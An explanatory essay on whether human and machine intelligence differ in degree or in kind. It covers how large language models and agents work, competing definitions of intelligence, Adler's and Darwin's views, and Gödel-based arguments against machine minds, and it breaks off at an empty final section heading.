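# Whether human and machine intelligence differ in kind: self-improvement, embodiment, intuition and integration

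## What is being compared: human minds and current AI systems

Philosophers compared thinking with machinery long before computers existed. The modern dispute is about whether human and machine intelligence differ in degree, so that both have the same properties but one has more of them, or in kind, so that people have something machines lack altogether. Writers who defend a difference in kind usually argue that people improve themselves, think with their bodies, judge by intuition, or have a single integrated mind where a machine has a collection of separate skills. Their opponents accept that these differences exist but hold that they are differences of degree and are shrinking.

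Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different systems in mind. "AI" may mean a bare neural network, a chatbot, or a thousand programs working together with tools and stored notes, and a claim that is true for one can be false for another.

### How developers make a model

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers first train to predict text. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of simple units, which loosely resemble nerve cells. Each connection between units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, gives the example of an image network. The network's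 early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

Training begins with an enormous collection of text, which software cuts into tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, about three-quarters of an English word on average. The network takes in a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm then looks at the token that did come next and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made it more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average, over the whole collection, of

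−log p(next token | the tokens before it).

The training loss on a token is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and about 6.9 if it gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The network can also process images alongside text, because software can cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers.

Predicting text is a simple task, but a network that represents some physics will predict the next line of a physics solution better than one that represents only common phrases, so training favours the physics. How far this goes is disputed. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, says that LLMs seem to have an internal model of the world and of people, but adds that not everyone agrees.

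Prediction training yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may respond to a question with five more questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that highly rated attempts become more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences between answers or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum is right. Automatic checks don't need a person to rate each attempt, so a model can practise mathematics and programming by trial and error on a vast scale. Such checks are much harder to devise for a task like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot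 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes this limit.

### How a model runs

When the model is used, it calculates probabilities for the next token, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats. This loop does not change the weights, so a conversation does not alter the weights used in the next one. Fellous and colleagues therefore count only two time scales in an LLM: pre-training, which is long and expensive, and use, which is fast and leaves the network unchanged. That simplifies a little, since developers do retrain models after release and issue new versions.

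Anything else the model can draw on has to be in its context window, the text and images it can process at once. The window of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds 1,000,000 tokens, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which is somewhat more than the whole of *War and Peace*. A model can learn new things from what is in the window, such as how to play an invented game from its rules. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its results disappear when the window is cleared. A model can also get recent news only through the window. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, but its training knowledge ends at 18 May, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

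Current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model not trained to reason this way answered "sugar cube" and justified it for each clue. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and preferred the coffee beans. Writing out the steps helps because each extra token brings another pass of calculation, and the steps go back into the context window, where the model can use them as scratch paper. The technique was fairly new in early 2025, but by November 2026 OpenAI's programming interface rejected any request to run GPT-6.2 Astra with its reasoning switched off.

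A model on its own only produces tokens. To act, it needs a harness (Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding), the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools. If the model outputs a request to run a program or open a web page, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. The harness can also save the model's notes in files and load them days later. Developers call the model and harness together an agent.

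Agents can also work in teams. A lead agent divides a job, starts more copies of a model, each with its own empty context window, and collects their results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes runs on loosely defined engineering work that last for days and involve hundreds of these subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. An LLM's weights hold no memory of last week, but an agent can remember it by keeping a folder of notes. Whether this amounts to learning is a fair question, but it has to be asked about the whole agent.

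### The human side

People keep learning throughout their lives, rather than in a training phase that ends. According to Fellous and colleagues, biological learning happens over seconds when getting used to a repeated sensation, hours when adjusting a movement, years in lifelong learning, and millennia in evolution. The brain also consolidates memories during sleep, with little damage to older ones. Its connections change through use, so people usually learn from a job while doing it.

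The brain runs a body through layers of control that range from spinal reflexes lasting milliseconds to the cortex's long-term plans. That body needs food, warmth and safety. Hunger, pain, fear and attachment make people want things before anybody sets them a task, and chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin adjust whole brain circuits as circumstances change. An LLM has no such needs. It gets its tendencies from training and its tasks from whoever writes the instructions.

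Human minds and LLMs are more alike than they seem in how much they learn from people. Children acquire language from the people around them, and with it most of what they will ever know; hardly anyone works out long division alone. Much of an LLM's training text is a written record of the same knowledge. Fellous and colleagues describe childhood as a period in which people learn about the world and take on their culture through reinforcement and imitation, which also roughly describes post-training.

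The quantities are very different, though. The leading companies do not publish the size of their best models, so several machine figures below are for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta documented in 2024.

| | Person | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion or more connections | 405 billion weights (Llama 3.1) |
| Language taken in | At most about 100 million words by age 13 | About 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3.1) |
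| Power while learning | About 20 watts for the brain | About 11 megawatts for 16,000 chips (Llama 3.1) |
| Energy spent on learning | About 3 megawatt-hours in 18 years | About 22,000 megawatt-hours (Llama 3.1) |
| Material in view at once | A handful of items in working memory | About 1 million tokens (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Speed of output | 2 to 3 spoken words a second | About 98 tokens a second (Claude Fable 5.2) |

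These comparisons are loose. A living connection between neurons does more than a single stored number can. The hundred-thousandfold gap in language also leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Training uses energy once, and the resulting model then serves every user. In 2025, Google estimated that a median text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. For short answers, the energy gap is therefore much larger in learning than in replying, though an agent that works for days uses far more energy than a short answer does.

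### Two definitions of intelligence

Which side of the table looks more intelligent depends on the definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed in 2007 that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. No procedure can compute K in general, so real tests can only approximate the formula. An agent that works out its surroundings sooner collects more reward, so the score reflects learning during the test, but it isn't adjusted for any experience the agent had beforehand.

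François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, objected to that omission in 2019. He argued that a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to almost any level of skill at a task, so we can learn little about the system from that skill. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his measure divides the difficulty of the generalisation a task demands by the system's built-in knowledge plus its experience, then averages the result over many tasks.

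Whether a current LLM or a twelve-year-old ranks higher on language depends on the definition of intelligence. The LLM writes competent prose in dozens of languages and drafts contracts and computer code. It achieves more goals in more settings than the child, so it ranks higher on Legg and Hutter's definition. The child ranks higher on Chollet's definition, which is based on learning efficiency, because the child became fluent from something like a hundred-thousandth as many words.

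The second ranking depends on whether the LLM's training counts as experience or as built-in knowledge. If it counts as experience, the LLM learns very inefficiently. If it counts as built-in knowledge, comparable to what evolution gave the child, then a trained model that plays an invented game after reading one page of rules has learned the game from almost no experience. Chollet's measure also counts built-in knowledge against a system, but nobody knows how to measure hundreds of millions of years of evolution and 15 trillion tokens on the same scale. Chollet proposed comparing only systems with similar starting knowledge, which is hard to arrange for a child and an LLM.

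Which definition is better depends on the purpose. The number of cases a diagnostician needed to study matters little to someone who wants a correct diagnosis, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how a system will cope with a disease that appeared last week.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Both definitions concern what a system does and how it acquired that ability, not whether it is conscious. A being is conscious, in the sense the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard in 1974, if there is something it is like to be that being, for example if it feels pain or sees red. Either definition allows a program to solve a great many problems without feeling anything, and an animal that solves few problems could still suffer intensely.

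Intelligence and consciousness may still turn out to be connected. Some theories tie consciousness to the way a brain shares information among its parts, which may also help it solve problems. Others tie consciousness to life itself. But without an argument for the connection, we can't infer that a machine doesn't really think because it feels nothing, or that it has an inner life because it gives a brilliant answer.

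Words such as "real" and "understanding" often obscure differences in what people mean by intelligence. Fellous and colleagues suggest that having a body may be crucial for moving from *simulated* general intelligence, which LLMs may already show, to *actual* general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition makes no such distinction, since a system that achieves the relevant goals has the intelligence. Anyone who distinguishes simulated from actual intelligence has some further property in mind, possibly consciousness, and should say what it is.

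### The strongest models in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly released models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it recommends for users' hardest projects (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Google's strongest model is Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu announced in October (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026).

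Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.2 give a rough idea of what current AI systems can do. With tools allowed, it scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. It scored 89.3% on a test of operating a computer and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, up from 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon did better on a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), in trials before release the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics.

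The research group METR instead measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task rather than how long the agent takes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November and found that public models are improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that on METR's original plot, the length of task the leading models could complete doubled every four months. The update added tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities still grew exponentially.

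OpenAI thinks it may already have passed a larger threshold. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the model had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), though Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left users to decide whether it meets the definition. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition, like Legg and Hutter's, is based on performance, and it ignores how much training the performance took. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, from a series of tests Chollet began to measure the learning of new skills.

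The same systems do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful; the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and of tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements, but conceded that the user experience could still be better.

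## What a difference in kind is, and what would make it permanent

Whether a difference is one of kind and whether it is permanent are separate questions. A little engineering can remove some differences in kind, while some differences in degree may last for ever. Writers who say that people and machines differ in kind usually mean that machines lack something no machine could ever have. METR's staff, for example, found nothing useful in the evaluations that AI models designed for them in 2026. Those models may have lacked something of that sort, or something that next year's models will have.

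### Degree, threshold and radical difference

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler defined the main terms in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967). He mostly compared people with other animals, but the book's first chapter, reprinted as *The Question About Man* (2011), also includes computers and robots.

Water at 80 °C and water at 20 °C differ in degree, because both have a temperature and one temperature is higher. Two things differ in kind if one has even a single property that the other lacks, though they may also differ in degree in many other ways.

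Adler then looked at what causes a difference in kind. Water at 1 °C flows, and ice at −1 °C doesn't, so the two differ in kind. The cause, however, is that the molecules in ice move less, which is a matter of degree. Adler called a difference like this superficial. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, put his definition into symbols. In slightly simplified form, x and y differ superficially in kind if x has some property Q, y lacks it, and the explanation is that

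P(x) > N ≥ P(y),

where P is a property that comes in degrees and N is a threshold. For water, Q is flowing, P is temperature and N is 0 °C.

A radical difference in kind can't be explained by an underlying difference in degree, because it rests on a factor that only one side has. Good examples are hard to find. Even the difference between a jellyfish, which uses nerve cells to coordinate its swimming, and a sponge, which has none, may not qualify. Sponge cells signal to one another with chemicals, and some sponges conduct electrical impulses, so a biologist could describe nerve cells as a more specialised version of something sponges already have. In *Intellect*, a reprint of a chapter he wrote about twenty years after the first book, Adler (2020) declined to give any example from nature because he expected that somebody would always find a difference in degree underneath. He thought a radical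 difference between people and animals would be the only break in the continuity of nature.

Economos objected that the definition is too easy to satisfy. It implies that a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and that every physical object differs radically from every other, because each occupies a place and time that nothing else does. Adler's scheme therefore needs to count only relevant properties. For intelligence, a missing factor could reasonably count as relevant only if it explains a difference in what humans and machines can do. An LLM's lack of a liver, for example, doesn't explain why it designs poor evaluations. Someone who says that a machine lacks a body, a life or a soul has to show that this affects its thinking.

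Even a radical difference can be temporary, since engineers can sometimes supply the missing factor. For example, early LLMs took in only text, but developers later added access to images. A superficial difference could also be permanent in practice if reaching the threshold cost more than anyone could ever pay.

### From Descartes to Darwin

René Descartes thought that animals were machines and that only people had a rational soul. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he described two tests that would expose a machine built to look like a person. The first was language. He thought a machine might speak words, or cry out when touched, but could not give a meaningful answer to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second was acting well in every situation. A machine might do some things better than any of us but would fail at others, because each of its parts would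 suit one particular action, while reason is an instrument that works on any occasion.

Descartes called it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough parts for all the occasions of life. The phrase then meant impossible for all practical purposes, which is a weaker claim than saying that such a machine would be a contradiction. His second test therefore rests on an estimate of how many parts an engineer could fit into a machine, assuming that each action needs roughly one mechanism. His prediction that machines would perform unevenly has held up better than this reason for it, since an LLM uses the same weights to write a sonnet and to answer a question about tax.

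Charles Darwin took the opposite view of animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he wrote that the difference in mind between people and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". He collected cases of memory, curiosity, imitation and simple reasoning in animals. He also argued that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is wider than the gap between an ape and a person, and that countless intermediate species fill the wider gap.

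That argument shows less than Darwin wanted, because gradual descent from apes is compatible with a superficial difference in kind, just as water cools continuously and still freezes. In *Man and brute, part 1*, a lecture on the same theme as the book, Adler attributed roughly this position to the scientists who classified fossil humans. According to him, they thought that brain size increased by degrees and that distinctively human behaviour appeared above a critical size.

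Adler himself argued that the difference was radical. He began by observing that only people speak in sentences that state things. To explain this, he said, we have to credit people with concepts. A rat can learn to look for food on square mats and will then choose squares of other sizes and colours, but it uses this ability only when a square is in front of it. A person with concepts can think about squares when none is present, and about things that nobody can perceive. Adler then argued that concepts are universal, because the concept of a triangle covers every triangle, while everything physical is a particular thing in a particular place and time. He concluded that concepts are not physical, and that although people need a brain to think, a brain is not sufficient.

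Economos agreed that people have concepts but rejected the last step. The word "triangle" is also general, but anyone who says it makes one particular sound. In the same way, a thought about all triangles can be one particular state of one brain. This seems right, since a single road sign can ban all lorries.

In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, the text of an August 1967 lecture, Adler (2007) proposes testing the question by building machines to play Alan Turing's game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. Adler argued that if judges could only guess which was which, matter could think and the human difference was superficial. If machine after machine failed, the view that the difference is radical would become more probable but never certain. He expected an answer in 50 to 150 years.

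A machine took 58 years to pass Adler's test. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, cite an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of cases. The conversations lasted five minutes, so a defender of Adler could ask for longer ones. Others deny that imitating a person's conversation shows thought, but Adler couldn't use that reply without giving up his own test.

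In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli continued the argument about animals. They accepted that human bodies and brains evolved gradually but argued that human minds differ in kind from animal minds. In their view, animals respond to relations they can perceive, but only people reason about the roles things play in a relation, whatever those things look like. They cited pigeons and baboons that had learned to tell a screen of identical icons from a screen of icons that were all different, but did much worse when the screen held only a few icons. This suggests that the animals were responding to how varied the screen looked and had no concept of sameness, which applies to two icons as well as to sixteen. Several commentaries published with the article disputed its interpretation of the animal evidence.

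Whoever is right about baboons, we can't apply the conclusion to machines. Penn and his colleagues used a computer model of analogical reasoning to suggest how a network of neurons might represent roles, so they evidently didn't think the human ability was beyond computation. Adler's best evidence about chimpanzees doesn't transfer to LLMs either. Laboratory chimpanzees learned several hundred symbols, but only for objects they had perceived, and Adler predicted that no chimpanzee would ever learn a symbol from a description. A child who hears that a kindergarten is a place where children play and learn can use the word before ever seeing one. An LLM trained only on text learns every word from other words, so it has the ability Adler thought distinctively human but lacks the perceptual one he granted to rats.

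### Four proposed ingredients of intelligence

Emmanuel Pothos, a psychologist, and Dominic Widdows, an independent researcher, come closer to Darwin. They ask what made achievements such as symphonies and quantum mechanics possible, and their answer is language plus four ingredients:

- Invention covers learning new skills, imagination, testing hypotheses and generalising. Their example is penicillin: the discovery was an accident, and Alexander Fleming's contribution was to see what the accident might be good for.
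- Inference is the ability to organise elementary thoughts and pieces of information into a complex whole.
- Self-awareness matters because a scientist has to know what she doesn't yet understand, which requires a sense of herself as separate from the world.
- Embodiment gives an agent needs that drive its behaviour, and gives it facts about the world to check its beliefs against.

Pothos and Widdows argue that many animals have all four to some extent and lack only complex language. They conclude that human intelligence doesn't differ qualitatively from that of many animals. Chatbots, by contrast, have language and can follow a complicated argument, but they have no body and, as far as anyone knows, no self-awareness. Pothos and Widdows also doubt that chatbots are inventive, because the new ideas chatbots produced tended to be false.

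Claude Fable 5.2 found new and correct solutions to two open problems in black hole physics, so the doubt about machine invention is now harder to defend.

The case for embodiment has a deeper difficulty. Pothos and Widdows say that it shouldn't matter how an agent produces intelligent behaviour, and that a good definition should allow for intelligence with a different body or none, but they then make a body a requirement. These claims are consistent only if embodiment is required for *human* intelligence, or for the few achievements they started from. If it is required for intelligence in general, the definition excludes the cases they wanted to leave open.

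### Results, method and physical make-up

Two systems can be alike in one respect and different in another. We can compare their results, the methods they use to reach them, and the material that carries out those methods. The neuroscientist David Marr popularized a similar division in 1982.

| Pair | Results | Method | Physical make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people multiply 25 by 16, one by long multiplication and one as 100 × 4 | Same | Different | Same |
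| One chess program runs on two makes of chip | Same | Same | Different |
| One person adds on an abacus, another by moving the beads of an imagined abacus | Same | Similar | Different |
| Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov play chess | Similar | Different | Different |

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) compares an abacus with mental arithmetic and a camera with vision to warn against assuming that similar results come from similar thinking. In her view, AI is best seen as a relationship in which an artefact appears to do people's cognitive work.

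A difference in method may become a difference in results when conditions change, even if, as Pothos and Widdows think, the method doesn't matter when the results are the same. The philosopher Nina Poth gives the example of lines of snow on a motorway. A self-driving car that has learned from ordinary roads may mistake them for lane markings, while a human driver sees that they are snow. A test on a dry day wouldn't reveal this difference, because both would drive equally well. So a critic who says that a machine gets the right answer in the wrong way should be able to describe a situation in which it will get the wrong answer. If no such situation exists, the objection is no longer about intelligence in the sense of what a system can do.

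Another easy mistake is to switch levels, concluding from a description of the parts alone that the whole lacks some property. LLMs are often dismissed because they only multiply numbers, which is true in the same sense that neurons only exchange electrical and chemical signals. Economos pointed out that a single molecule has no temperature, although a kettle of molecules does, because temperature is a property of large collections.

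The human brain has components, such as living cells, that the chips running an LLM lack entirely. Under Adler's definition, this makes a radical difference easier to establish between people and machines than between people and chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours. Establishing it still requires showing that the living cells produce an ability that chips cannot.

### Four grounds for calling a limit fixed

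A limit is permanent only for a particular class of systems, and the wider the class, the stronger the claim. If no computer can do something, then no LLM can, but something no LLM can do may still be possible for another kind of program.

The strongest of the usual grounds for a permanent difference in kind is a theorem about all computers. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and faster chips or better training cannot change this. Adler's argument about concepts, if it worked, would apply even more widely, to everything physical. But a theorem about computers separates them from people only if people can do what computers provably cannot, and that needs a separate argument.

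The next ground is a limit of one architecture, meaning the way a system's parts connect. The perceptron, an early neural network, is a famous example. A simple one takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁a + w₂b is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. To compute the function XOR, it must output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. With one input on, this requires w₁ > t and w₂ > t. With both off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so t can't be negative. With both on, we need w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. But the first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t, which is at least t because t isn't negative. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, however long the training lasts.

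Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published results of this type in *Perceptrons* (1969). Their proof was correct, but it covered a much smaller class of systems than readers assumed, and adding one layer of units removes the problem. Minsky and Papert knew about deeper networks but suspected, without proof, that studying them would lead nowhere. As Pothos and Widdows recount, much of the field then turned to systems of logic and explicit rules for decades, and today's chatbots come from the line of research it had set aside.

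Current LLMs have architectural limits too. A standard model does a bounded amount of calculation for each token, so it can't solve some long step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. It can get around that limit by writing out a chain of thought, without any change to the network.

A limit that comes from one way of training is weaker still, because the same network may learn by another method. Deeper networks could represent XOR long before backpropagation gave researchers a good general way to train them in the 1980s. Similarly, the first AlphaGo used databases of human Go games. Any limit that learning from human games places on a program would not apply to its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules, played against itself and became stronger than the original. Pothos and Widdows think that training bigger and better chatbots will probably not lead to general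 intelligence. That forecast is about one kind of training, and it could be true without ruling out others.

Limits of present engineering are the weakest grounds for claiming a permanent difference in kind, and they supply most of the examples people quote. In March 2025, Pothos and Widdows asked ChatGPT for a diagram of a chessboard at the start of a game and for a C major scale in musical notation. The pictures had style, but the details were wrong. Pothos and Widdows wrote that the fault lay in "basic awareness" and that the system could not see what it was doing. Five weeks later, after an upgrade, they repeated the requests and got visibly more accurate pictures, which they printed alongside the first ones.

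That episode shows how "AI cannot do X" changes its meaning without the evidence getting any stronger. It begins as a report about one product on one day, becomes a statement about chatbots, and ends as a statement about what machines lack. Sammons (2026) makes a similar shift in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming* when he says that AI covers a thin slice of intelligence and that general intelligence therefore isn't happening "any time soon, if ever". AI's narrow coverage in 2026 might support "any time soon", but "if ever" needs one of the stronger grounds.

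The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to protein models, chess programs, translation software and chatbots alike. She is criticizing the industry's promises, but her argument is an equally good reason to be careful with sweeping claims about what AI cannot do, because "AI" has no definite referent in those claims either.

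Optimists make the reverse mistake when they conclude that something will happen soon because nothing forbids it. Masley avoids this in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*. He reasons that everything in the brain is physical, so a machine that does everything a brain does must be possible in principle, but he adds that it might be thousands of years away. His premise is popular but contested. In a survey he cites, 52% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

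### Who holds which view in 2026

In September 2026 the science magazine *Undark* published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts, including Bender, on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, reports in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?* that most of them took the two kinds of intelligence to be fundamentally different. Bender's reason was that people attach meaning to words, but Downes asks how people do that. He is unconvinced because the experts didn't explain what makes the difference, and he suspects they don't know. He thinks human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same, with limited differences that come from what they are physically made of.

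Downes is right that we have little basis for saying that machines lack an ability nobody can explain in people. But the same ignorance also weakens his own view, because without knowing how people do it, we don't know that machines do it the same way. He states his view in one sentence and doesn't argue for it.

Other writers make narrower claims, several of them compatible. Pothos and Widdows see a graded scale on which chatbots lack particular ingredients. The psychologist Alison Gopnik also writes about particular abilities. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) is about what AI *still* can't do, and "still" implies that the gap may be temporary. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sees a difference in method. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents her case that AI doesn't think or reason as people do, and she has used the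 phrase "alien intelligence". The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel prefers "strange intelligence", for a system whose strengths and weaknesses form a pattern unlike ours. Mitchell and Schwitzgebel could both be right even if machines outperformed people at everything. Greg Brockman's remark that GPT-6 Astra had reached general intelligence was about results, so it doesn't contradict them.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues that *consciousness* is more likely to belong to life than to computation, though he is often counted among those who see a permanent difference between human and machine intelligence.

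The boldest claims are about computation itself. Bender calls it an unfounded assumption that learning and intelligence are computable. If she is right, whether they are computable remains an open question. *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?* (Sandle, 2026) reviews a book in which Denning asks which parts of human intelligence we should not mistake for computation. Jonathan Bartlett of the Blyth Institute goes further in Mind Matters' *Why I Doubt That AI Can Match the Human Mind* (2019), arguing that computers can only derive consequences from axioms that people give them, whereas people find new axioms. He calls this a difference of kind that no increase in speed could remove. He bases the claim about computers on Turing's theorem, and the claim about people on the history of mathematics, in which new axioms have kept appearing. Related arguments draw on Kurt Gödel's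 results in logic. Bartlett concedes that people might also have a fixed stock of axioms, which they haven't yet exhausted. If so, the theorem would set the same limit for people and computers.

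## Arguments from logic and computation that no machine could match the mind

Bartlett's argument about axioms is one of several attempts to settle the question by proof. Each combines mathematics with at least one claim about people, so both parts need checking.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, exact enough for a computer to check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth.

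Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned "this is a proof of that formula" into a relation between whole numbers. For any system F, he could then construct a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly if F does not prove G. If F proved G, F could also prove that such a proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true. Adding G to the axioms makes G provable, but the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

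The British philosopher John Lucas used this theorem against the idea that minds are machines in 1961. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

1. If a mathematician's mind is a machine, some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical statements she can come to know.
2. F is consistent, because whatever she knows is true.
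3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G.
4. By following Gödel's reasoning, she can come to know that G is true.
5. So she can know something F does not prove, and her mind is not a machine.

Premise 1 is less clear than it looks. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the logician Stewart Shapiro, who asks which machine, which outputs and which human the claim is about. A real mathematician asserts only finitely many statements before she dies, and a trivial program could print them all. Lucas therefore has to mean what she could know with unlimited time, paper and concentration. It is hard to say which facts about an actual person would settle what she could know under those conditions.

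Most critics attack premise 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that F can prove this conditional too. But F cannot prove its own consistency, so the mathematician does better than F only if she knows that F is consistent. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) calls it problematic to assume that people can always come to know the Gödel sentence of a consistent system.

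History supports this doubt. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he took to be laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. A system that captured everything a mathematician could ever know would presumably be far longer and messier than Frege's, and she would have to be certain that it contained no contradiction. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that she might well be a machine but be unable to find out which one. Gödel himself concluded only, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve.

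People also have blind spots of the kind Lucas found in machines. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't. This hardly shows that everyone else has a kind of mind he lacks.

The argument also assumes a machine that never makes mistakes. Alan Turing said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can *prove*, but not what a computer can print, guess or later retract. An LLM can state that some Gödel sentence is true, give a good argument for it, and then be wrong about something else. Mathematicians work in much the same way, with better checking. The machine's circuits may follow consistent rules even though its statements about mathematics are inconsistent.

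Penrose replied that individual slips are irrelevant because mathematicians can recognise and correct them. His argument concerned what the mathematical community would regard as unassailably true after careful checking. He also denied that defenders of the machine view could appeal to an unknowable F in the case of AI. Engineers who wrote the learning rules for a robot mathematician would know those rules, and could in principle use them to work out a system that captured the robot's settled beliefs. This is a better argument than the original, but someone would still have to know that the resulting system was consistent. Knowing how developers trained a network does not establish that all its considered mathematical judgements are consistent.

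His most careful argument does not require the mathematician to inspect F. Suppose she accepts "I am F". She trusts her own settled beliefs, so she concludes that F proves only truths, and that the same holds for F′, the system formed by adding "I am F" to F. She must therefore accept the Gödel sentence of F′, which F′ does not prove. But F′ was supposed to prove everything she could establish on the assumption that she is F, so the assumption leads to a contradiction.

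In 1995 David Chalmers showed that the argument's weak point is the reasoner's certainty that all her settled beliefs are true. By Gödel's theorem, that certainty leads any reasoner who knows enough arithmetic into contradiction, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. She can avoid the contradiction by admitting, as most people would, that some belief of hers might be false, even if she doesn't know which.

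Penrose went on to look in physics for what he thought computers lacked, and with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he proposed that quantum processes inside neurons do something no computer can. The proposal needs a new, non-computable physical law, because a conventional computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, though often very slowly. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the computational theory of mind, still cites both the Gödel argument and the quantum proposal as support. But without a sound Gödel argument, there is little reason to expect a non-computable law. Gödel's theorem does not settle the psychological question of how mathematicians come to see that something is true.

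### Brains as unpredictable systems

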